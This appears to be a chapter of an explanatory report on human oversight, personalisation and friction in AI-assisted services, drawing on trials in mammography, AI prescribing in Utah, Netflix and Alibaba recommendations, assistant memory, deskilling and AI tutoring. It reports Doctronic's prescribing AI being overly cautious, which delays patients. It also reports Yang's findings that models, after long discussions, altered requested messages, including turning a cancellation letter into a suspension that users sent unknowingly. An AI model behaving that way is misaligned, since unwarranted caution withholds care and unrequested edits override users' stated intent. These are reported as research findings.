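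Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the standard all-human method. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, so the extra detection did not come from raising more false alarms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a research review, gives the trial's detection rates as 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Without AI, screening would probably have missed about 75 of the cancers it found among the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group. AI support also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

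It is less certain how many women will live longer as a result. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were 12% less common with AI, but the plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but not that it was better. Some of the extra cancers found with AI might never have caused harm, as *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* discusses. However, Gommers and colleagues found that AI improved detection of invasive cancers but not of "in situ" ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Harmless growths are therefore less likely to account for most of the gain.

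The trial is evidence against keeping two human readers for every scan. It can't show whether screening could do without radiologists, because a person read every scan. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing that. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone detected 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, a difference small enough to meet the trial's standard for being no worse. One radiologist working with AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists.

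### Reducing checks in stages in Utah

Where no such trial exists, an organisation can start with full human review and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI, and in October 2026 Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments there. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out three stages, based on the company's announcement.

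| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians separately approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every side effect or case the AI passes on | None given |

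To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI system and physicians, no serious harm to patients and written approval from the state. The company's contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also forbids it to disclaim liability in its terms of service for physical or medical harm that the AI's output causes.

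The first stage can reveal common errors but not rare ones. A standard rule of thumb divides three by the number of cases, so if 100 patients come to no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 such patients, the limit is about 0.6%. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the long-run rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 98%. These margins are easier to accept for acne creams than for drugs that can kill. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's medical adviser as saying that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and that physicians, not AI, handle treatments other than creams and similar products.

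Utah has set stricter conditions for Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric medication. It must show more than 98% agreement over 250 requests before physicians stop checking each one in advance, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. It then needs more than 99% agreement over the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards, before the state allows it to move to random samples.

An older pilot shows that agreement between physicians and AI can be hard to interpret. Doctronic's AI has handled prescription renewals in Utah since January 2026. In the first five months it recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, who judged it overly cautious in 31% of them. When the AI is too cautious,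 patients wait for a check they didn't need and may run out of medicine.

When the first physician wanted more information before renewing a prescription, a second reviewed the case and usually disagreed with the first. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two accepted 97% of the AI's recommendations. This figure overstates how well the AI did, because a second physician reviewed a case only when the first had doubts. Nobody was likely to notice if the first physician approved a renewal too readily. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review.

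In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for Doctronic's pilot to stop. They argued that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment of side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every decision. Physicians were still reviewing every decision seven months after the launch, so the pilot had not yet shown whether it was safe to relax the checks.

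### When a signature adds only delay

The state's assurance depends on how well physicians review the decisions. A reviewer who approves everything leaves decisions exactly as accurate as before, but everyone has to wait for the signature. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the report was right, doctors signed the refusals without judging the claims themselves.

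Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that required or recommended human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. They defer to bad recommendations, overrule good ones, and struggle to tell the difference. He argues that the policies can therefore make matters worse by giving governments an excuse to use faulty algorithms and letting them blame front-line staff for the results. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

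Defenders of human review can reply that it fails when organisations set it up badly. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where staff used an algorithm's risk scores to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made some scores wrong. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They had heard the allegations and could look up the family's records, which gave them independent grounds to doubt a score.

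Reviewers also need time and authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies two ideas from research on human organisations. The first is "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. The paper argues that organisations need to find the equivalent limit for people overseeing AI, beyond which tiredness causes too many errors. The second is the "authority gradient", a gap in status or expertise so large that junior people don't speak up. A junior claims handler who has to justify every disagreement with a highly rated AI system may be reluctant to object for the same reason. Reviewers who rarely make decisions themselves may also lose the skill to notice errors.

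Tomašev and colleagues recommend matching oversight to the task, with stricter control where mistakes are serious or hard to undo. When the AI system proposes to refuse a large claim, for example, Marta's insurer might give an adjuster the full file, half an hour to review it and the power to pay the claim. The insurer could test this by adding claims with known answers to the adjuster's queue, then counting how many wrong refusals the adjuster corrects and how many right ones the adjuster reverses.

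## What is lost when a service personalises less?

Marta's insurer can let an adjuster make the final decision on her claim and still tailor everything else she sees, from the order of its repair offers to the price of her next policy. Some people want control over the tailoring too. They can refuse to share data or ask for the same list as everyone else, but the results may then suit them less well. Experiments at Netflix and Alibaba have measured that loss, although the largest figures are for losses to the companies.

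### How personalisation works, and where people can step in

A streaming service records what each person watches, searches for and abandons. It uses these records to predict how likely the person is to choose each title, and puts the most likely ones near the top of the screen. It then adds what the person does next to the records.

Many systems make the prediction by describing people and products with numbers. Suppose each film has a score for comedy and a score for suspense, and each viewer has a weight for both. The predicted appeal of a film is

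(comedy weight × comedy score) + (suspense weight × suspense score)

For a viewer with weights of 0.9 for comedy and 0.2 for suspense, a film that scores 0.8 for comedy and 0.1 for suspense gets 0.74. A film that scores 0.3 and 0.9 gets 0.45, so it ranks lower. Real systems derive far more numbers from people's behaviour, and most don't correspond to anything with a name, so it is hard to show viewers a profile they could usefully correct.

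An AI assistant with memory looks up stored facts about the user, adds them to the question and writes an answer based on both.

| What the person does | What changes | Likely cost to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to share data | The system has less to predict from | Suggestions drift towards whatever is popular |
| Edits a profile | Predictions use the corrected interests | Time and attention |
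| Chooses a plain ranking | The order follows date, price or popularity | More scrolling and searching |
| Switches off an assistant's memory | Answers draw only on the current conversation | Explaining the background again |

### Netflix without personal recommendations

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) modelled the choices of about two million American Netflix subscribers over 35 days, then simulated what they would have watched with other recommendations. If everyone got the same list of popular titles, the chance that a subscriber watched anything on a given day would fall by 12%. Random recommendations would cut it by 16%. A basic version of the personalised method that Netflix used ten years earlier would cut it by only 4%, keeping two-thirds of the viewing gained by replacing a popularity list with current personalisation.

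No subscriber saw these simulated screens. To check the model, the researchers ran a real experiment that made some categories of title more prominent for eight groups of about a million people each. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift correlated with the actual shifts at 0.86. The 12% may still be too low, because the simulation assumes that people would trust a generic list as much as today's suggestions. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it.

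Even so, 88% of the viewing would remain without any personalised recommendations. Subscribers could still search for a title or continue a series they had started.

### Alibaba without personal data

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* describes a one-day trial in the summer of 2019 that covered 555,800 customers of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. Researchers working with the company withheld personal data from the homepage recommendations of a randomly chosen group. The algorithm could not use these customers' demographics or past browsing, clicks and purchases, so it recommended popular products instead.

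*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a summary of the trial by the USC Marshall business school, reports that purchases fell by 81%, but that figure covers only purchases made through the homepage recommendations. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, also tracked what the same customers bought through the search bar, where they did most of their shopping. The loss across both channels combined was much smaller.

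| Change without personal data | Homepage | Search | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products viewed | −33% | +7% | −13% |
| Clicks | −84% | +6% | −40% |
| Orders | −86% | +7% | −9% |
| Spending | −81% | +6% | −5% |

The estimate of a 5% fall in spending is so imprecise that there may have been no fall at all. The fall in orders is more certain. Customers who lost their personal recommendations also had to work harder to find what they bought. When the homepage showed 91% fewer clothes, for instance, people looked at 9% more clothes through search. In the categories that interested them most, they also typed longer and more specific queries. The trial's results don't include a value for this extra effort.

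Some of the lost orders may have been purchases that people would never have thought of without a prompt. Without personal data, the homepage showed more than four times as much furniture and groceries as before, and customers then viewed 26% more of both through search. Recommendations evidently create some wants as well as meeting existing ones.

The trial also lasted only a day. A shop that had to manage without personal data for years could improve its search and categories, and customers could get used to the change or go elsewhere.

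### Small sellers and people with unusual needs

Average results don't show who relies most on personalisation. According to CKGSB (2024), the business school where the trial's lead researcher teaches, withholding personal data cut the range of products on Alibaba's homepage from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 products took 90% of the recommended slots. Homepage sales fell by 90% for small and medium-sized sellers and by 79% for leading ones, so leading sellers kept about twice the share of their earlier sales. USC Marshall's statement that large merchants were not much affected is hard to reconcile with a 79% fall.

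These figures are also for the homepage, which brought in only about 13% of what customers spent through the two channels. If that share was the same for small sellers, they lost about 12% of their sales before any recovery through search. A small shop with thin margins could still struggle to survive that loss.

Browsing and purchases fell most among women, people new to the site and people in smaller cities and towns, according to USC Marshall. Yuan and colleagues found that experienced customers adapted better. Someone who knows the name of the wide-fitting shoe they need can search for it, while a newcomer may not know that the shop sells one.

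Personalisation does less for very rare tastes. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 60-day experiment with 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. Some received every update to the recommendation algorithm, while others kept the version from before the experiment. The updates moved viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles and towards moderately popular ones, but the least popular half of titles gained almost nothing.

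According to the researchers, the algorithm recommends something popular instead of an obscure title because few people have watched the obscure one, which leaves little evidence about who else would like it. If they are right, a viewer with moderately unusual tastes has the most to lose from a plain list, while a viewer with very rare tastes has to search either way.

### Less engagement is not always a loss to the user

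Companies often treat clicks, viewing time and sales as signs that customers are better off. But a click shows only that a picture or headline attracted someone, and a long session can mean they enjoyed themselves or couldn't find anything to watch. A purchase shows that the buyer wanted the product at the time, though they may return it a week later. Satisfaction is a person's own opinion of the service, and wellbeing is how their life is going more generally. Zielnicki and colleagues say they make no precise claim about how much personalisation benefits users.

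In the Netflix experiment, subscribers with the updated algorithm watched for 0.37% more hours and started 1.2% more distinct titles. They gave 0.57% more positive ratings, so they found more titles they liked, but the share of plays they rated positively fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to try extra titles that they liked less than their usual choices.

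Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, randomly gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms than people who kept the usual algorithm, about a fifth less on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram, but their political attitudes did not change measurably. The chronological feed showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook.

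In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) asked users of Twitter, now X, to judge posts from their own feeds. Users did not prefer the political posts the platform's algorithm picked for them to those in a chronological feed. The algorithm favoured posts they were likely to react to, including ones that made them angry.

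The closest evidence on wellbeing comes from people who stopped using the platforms altogether. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the same election. Their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, compared with people who left for only one week. These gains are very small, and they can't show how a less personalised feed would affect users. But they do show that people can stop using a platform entirely without feeling worse.

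### The EU's option of a feed without profiling

European law gives users of the largest platforms a choice about personalisation. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour.

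The law doesn't require this version to be the default. It also doesn't have to be chronological, so people give up different things on different platforms. When the rule took effect in 2023, TikTok offered a feed of videos that were popular locally and worldwide, which is close to the popularity list in the Netflix simulation. Meta let people see Stories and Reels on Facebook and Instagram only from accounts they followed, newest first, so they lost suggestions from accounts they didn't follow.

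The number of people who use such an option is a poor guide to how many want it, because it also depends on how easily they can find the option and whether it stays on. In October 2025, in a case brought by the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the option easier to reach and to respect the user's choice. Facebook and Instagram had been returning people to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another section. Having to choose the same feed every day is sludge, and it would reduce use even among people who strongly preferred that feed.

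### AI assistants that remember

People can give up personalisation in AI assistants by turning off memory. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how much they would miss it by having 87 people compare pairs of answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. The same AI model wrote both answers, but it received notes about the person's life and preferences for only one of them. When the model had ordinary instructions to use the notes where relevant, people preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. In the rest, they judged the two answers about the same.

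Whether people preferred answers that used memory depended on the model and its instructions. When the researchers told the models to use memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer, people preferred the answer with memory slightly more often, by 43.3% to 40.6%. When the models used personal details wherever possible, people preferred the answer without memory by 49.3% to 34.6%. With ordinary instructions, people preferred answers with memory from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro they preferred those without it by almost two to one.

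The researchers chose pairs in which memory had made a large difference, so the results don't describe everyday questions, where the two answers might be nearly identical. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. Rating single answers also misses one of memory's main benefits, which is that users don't have to repeat themselves. An assistant that remembered Marta's leak could help with her appeal next month without asking what had happened.

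*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also found that automated judges, which developers often use in place of human ones, chose answers that used memory much more often than the users did. A company that relied on such judges could keep adding personal details that its customers don't want.

Users can usually control memory, if they know about it. Instructions to survey participants in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) show that ChatGPT's settings had a "Personalization" page, where people could switch memory off and view saved entries. The survey also asked whether they had known about the feature. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on past conversations as well as saved entries. This makes memory harder to control, because users can read and delete saved entries but can't easily see what the assistant will infer from hundreds of old chats. A temporary chat, which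 neither uses nor adds to memory, lets people avoid personalisation for one question without losing it everywhere.

An assistant's picture of its user can also get in the way when the user changes their mind. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, had six AI models discuss a staffing decision with a simulated executive over ten rounds. The executive then asked for a message that went against the direction of the discussion. Five of the models also received the same requests with no earlier conversation, and wrote the message all 130 times. After the discussion, the six models wrote it in 197 of 270 runs, and 71 of those messages contained changes the executive hadn't asked for.

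Yang then tested how people respond to such changes, using scripted replies in place of a live model. In a fictional investment exercise, 60 participants asked for a letter cancelling their investment but received one that only suspended it, and 45 of them sent it. Many may have been content with a suspension, because 43% of participants who received the correct letter said afterwards that they would rather suspend. But 11 of the 45 still said that they wanted to cancel. Participants rated the assistant that altered the letter as no more intent on changing their minds than one that did as they asked.

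Yang studied long conversations, not memory saved between them, so switching memory off would not have prevented the problem. Starting a new conversation might have, but the user would have had to explain everything again.

### Manipulation and personal prices

The data that helps a company find what suits someone can also help it find their weak points. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) showed Facebook users beauty adverts written for either extraverts or introverts. Adverts that matched the viewer's personality led to about 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. Critics replied that Facebook's own system had influenced who saw each advert, so the effect may be smaller. Sales figures also don't show whether an advert helped people find a product they liked or played on their insecurities. The European Commission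 has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative design and unfair personalisation.

Companies can also personalise prices. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra (2023) used a pricing experiment at the recruitment site ZipRecruiter to predict what each business customer would pay. Personal prices would raise expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price. More than 60% of customers would benefit, mostly smaller or more price-sensitive ones, but customers as a group would be worse off because the rest would lose more. A ban on personal pricing would therefore leave customers better off overall but raise the price for many who can least afford it.

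Marta's premium could depend on this kind of prediction. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that home and motor insurers had been raising prices for customers they expected to renew without shopping around. In *General Insurance Pricing Practices* (2020), it estimated that 6 million of these customers would have saved £1.2 billion in a year by paying the average price for their risk. Since January 2022 insurers have had to offer renewing customers a price no higher than they would offer an equivalent new customer, though they can still charge Marta more because her pipes are old.

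## When does friction help the person who bears it?

Waiting, checking and extra effort can sometimes help the person who puts up with them. An extra step can make someone look again at a decision, keep them practising a skill, or give them time to change their mind. Experiments have found evidence for each of these benefits, and also for friction that annoyed people and achieved nothing.

### A second look at AI advice

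People often accept AI advice without examining it, because checking every suggestion takes effort and most suggestions are right. Psychologists call a step that breaks this habit a cognitive forcing function. Medicine and aviation used such steps first, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider another diagnosis before settling on their first.

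In the best-known experiment with AI advice, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave advice that was right for 75% of the meals. Some people saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click a button to see the advice, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while they saw a message that the AI was processing the image.

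| Correct choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct choices, though people with no AI still did much better. Across all the meals, the forcing designs made almost no difference, probably because they also led people to reject good advice. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with a forcing design and 72% without one. If those rates held for other AI systems, forcing designs would lower accuracy wherever the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. The five-point gap could be chance, but it fits the earlier arithmetic on human review, which showed that a reviewer who improves the results of a poor AI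 system can worsen those of a good one.

Participants rated the forcing designs 2.95 out of 5 for complexity, compared with 2.64 when the advice appeared immediately. People who liked and trusted a design less tended to catch more of the AI's mistakes with it. The forcing designs helped people spot the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, whether or not they enjoyed hard thinking, but only those who enjoyed it clearly got better at choosing the replacement too.

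Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy hard thinking. The paper also cites five experiments, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced blind acceptance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Making checks easier may therefore work better than making people wait. Marta's insurer could show its adjuster the stained photograph next to the clause that excludes slow leaks, so comparing them takes seconds.

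### Why people click through prompts

People who see unnecessary prompts learn to ignore later ones. Suppose a bank warns customers about scams before every payment, and one payment in 1,000 is a scam. A customer who always presses "continue" is right 999 times out of 1,000, so reading the warning soon seems pointless. If the bank warned only about the riskiest 2% of payments, and these included half of the scams, one warning in 40 would be justified. Customers would get no warning about the other half of the scams, but they would have more reason to read the warnings they did see.

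Doctors face the same problem with software that warns about drug interactions and allergies. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many of the overrides were justified, which is why doctors form the habit. Anthony Vance and colleagues (2018) followed phone users for three weeks as they installed apps, and found that they heeded privacy warnings less and less. The decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing, though a new design doesn't make an unnecessary warning useful.

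### Doctors who stop practising without AI

People build skills by trying something, getting it wrong and working out why. If AI does the task, they lose the practice, and experts may slowly lose skills they already have.

The most widely discussed evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done in the three months before the centres introduced AI with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after.

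If AI caused that fall, doctors working without it missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than before. But nobody assigned the periods or patients at random, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. The season or another change at the centres could also have contributed. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

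A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
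|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last. The trial was small, so the experienced doctors' true rate could still have fallen to about 23%. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. Based on the two studies, lasting harm to experienced doctors is possible but far from established.

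Making doctors practise without AI also has a downside, which falls mostly on patients. Going by the raw Norwegian figures, less experienced doctors working without AI would miss polyps in about 76 more patients per 1,000. A hospital could reduce the number of missed polyps by having trainees search each section of bowel themselves before switching on the AI for a second look, but the examination would take longer.

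### Programmers who don't learn their own code

Programming experiments can give firmer evidence about learning because researchers can assign AI access at random. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. This group scored 17% lower on a later quiz taken without AI, a gap of about two grades. On average, they were also not significantly faster at the tasks, because some spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant. Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, supported the research, so the result goes against its commercial interest.

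How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. People who left all the coding to AI finished in about 19.5 minutes and scored 39%, while those who let AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result took 24 minutes and scored 86%. If the questioning caused the difference, it more than doubled scores and added about four and a half minutes of work. But participants chose their own approach, and the 26 people with AI fell into six groups, so a few keen learners could account for much of the gap.

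In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students create a simple web game, either with an AI agent that edited their code directly or with a chatbot that added friction by offering only short, generic examples. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately but understood their own code much less well. When everyone had to extend their game without the agent, those who had used it did not do much better, despite starting from better code. Students preferred the agent even though they reported understanding less with it.

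Their preference may be reasonable, since a student who will only ever need one working web page has little use for the understanding they lose. That understanding matters more for someone who will later have to find faults in AI's code. Balepur and colleagues also found that novices with the agent produced code as accurate as experts did, so a teacher or employer who sees only the finished work may not notice what someone has failed to learn.

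*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. It followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. People whose activity showed stronger signs that AI was replacing their practice improved more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite contests. The study inferred AI use from patterns of activity. Loss of interest could also explain the result, since people who were losing interest might both practise less and rely on AI more.

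### AI tutors that withhold the answer

The largest trials are in education, and two from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes used Google's AI tutor in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other classes, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. At the University of Maryland, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add an AI tutor to their courses, which had 2,379 students (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Among classes taking the same course, grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor, and participation in online coursework was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

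The tutor in Sierra Leone asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave a direct solution in only 2%. Teachers also planned the lessons, put students in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. The Maryland tutor, by contrast, answered questions directly unless an instructor changed the setting, and only two instructors ended the term with the guiding version switched on. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work.

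This evidence doesn't settle whether withholding answers helps and giving them harms. The education researcher Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the Maryland students offered the tutor ever used it, and about 40% of those had a single session. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations. If the whole fall came from the 15%, each of them would have had to drop by nearly two standard deviations on average, enough to take an average student almost to the bottom of the class. A few chats with a tutor can't plausibly do that. Grades might have fallen because the tutor's presence encouraged students to use other AI tools, or because the two groups of instructors differed by chance in how they taught and graded.

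The Sierra Leone result is more convincing, since most students used the tutor for at least 12 hours and an outside firm ran the tests. But Google was still testing its own product, and the plausible range for the gain is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. The trial also compared the tutor with ordinary lessons, not with a tutor that gives answers, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from withholding answers. Stronger students gained more, and Google estimates that a student who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06.

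An earlier experiment did isolate the effect of withholding answers. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested AI help for maths practice with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower in an exam without AI than students who had practised without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so the added friction prevented the harm but did not produce a gain.

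Other kinds of friction did not help or made results worse. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment in which 334 university students prepared for an exam that paid them for doing well. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, but students who had to read alone before using it scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than those who could use it from the start. In a maths experiment reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), requiring three correct answers in a row did not by itself improve later test results. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested an AI tutor set up to coach students rather than give answers. Students in the 18 Tennessee schools seldom used it, and their gains were small and similar to those from the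 same software without a tutor.

Friction seems to help learning when it makes students do the thinking they need to practise, and to hurt it when it keeps them from an explanation they need. Instructors may be well placed to tell the difference. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), AI tools that instructors designed for their own classes raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, mostly in supervised exams on paper.

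### Time to change one's mind

A delay puts time between an impulse and acting on it. While someone waits, anger or excitement can fade, a friend can offer an opinion, and new information can arrive. None of this helps if the person spends the wait thinking about nothing else, or can't easily back out at the end.

David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen (2023) tested one sec, an app that interrupts people when they open another app they want to use less, such as Instagram. It makes them wait a few seconds and then asks whether they still want to continue. Over six weeks, 280 users backed out 36% of the time. By the end, they were trying to open those apps 37% less often than in the first week. In a follow-up experiment, the offer to back out had the largest effect and the delay a smaller one, while a message asking people to reflect had little effect.

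People waited a few seconds each time, even when they had a good reason to open the app. These users had installed one sec because they wanted to cut down, and the same delay could simply annoy people who had never asked for it. Riedel also develops one sec. The main results lack a comparison group, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

Letting people undo a choice is often less of a burden than making them wait before they make it. EU law gives shoppers 14 days to cancel most online purchases, so people who are sure of what they want lose no time. But someone who regrets a purchase has to remember the right and take the trouble to use it. A compulsory wait makes more sense for choices that are hard to reverse, such as sending money to a stranger.

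### Telling useful friction from sludge

Four questions help to separate useful friction from sludge:

- Who benefits from the extra step?
- Is the effort in proportion to what is at stake?
- Would people endorse the step afterwards, knowing how things turned out?
- Can they switch it off?

The question about endorsement is asked afterwards because people tend to dislike effort while they are making it, as the ratings in the meal experiment show. The answers should come from a random sample of everyone who encountered the step. A bank that surveyed only customers it had saved from fraud would overestimate how many customers endorse the step. Endorsement is also weak evidence when people can't see what they gained. A programmer, for example, rarely knows which future mistake a little extra understanding will prevent.

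Suppose Marta gives up on her insurer and hires a builder to lay a new floor for £4,000. An email that seems to come from the builder asks her to send the money to a new account. Before the payment goes through, her bank tells her that the name on the account doesn't match and asks whether she has checked the details by ringing a number she already had. If the email is a fraud, Marta benefits directly from this step. The bank benefits too, because British banks have had to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud since October 2024. The step would look more like sludge if the bank used the warning mainly to refuse refunds to customers who had clicked past it.

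Whether the check is worth Marta's time depends on the size of the payment. If it takes 40 seconds and she values her time at £12 an hour, it costs her about 13p. Suppose one such payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and the check stops a tenth of the frauds. It then saves an average of 40p on a payment of £4,000 but less than half a penny on one of £40. With these made-up but reasonable figures, the check is worthwhile only for payments above about £1,300. A bank that used it on every payment would waste customers' time and teach them to click through it even when it mattered.

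Most customers would probably endorse an occasional check of this kind, though the bank should ask them. Customers should also be able to switch it off for people they pay regularly. But a fraudster on the phone can tell a victim to turn off every protection, so the bank could delay the change until the next day. Marta would still control the setting, but she couldn't switch the check off immediately under pressure.

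A phone menu that hides the option of speaking to a person does badly on all four questions. Say Marta's insurer makes callers listen to five recorded options, none of which leads to a person, and connects them to staff only if they stay silent through the menu twice. The insurer saves money when callers give up. Marta faces the same obstacle over a £4,000 claim as someone asking for a copy of a letter. She is unlikely to be glad of it afterwards, even if she gets through. She also can't switch it off, because it deters callers only as long as they don't know how to get past it.

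The insurer might reply that the menu sends callers to the right team and keeps the queue short for people who need an adjuster. That may be partly true, and one question about the reason for the call could easily save Marta from explaining her leak twice. The insurer can test this by telling callers at the start that they can press 0 for a person at any time. Many callers will keep using the menu if it helps them, so if nearly everyone presses 0, it mainly benefited the insurer.

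## How much will people pay or wait to keep a human or keep control?

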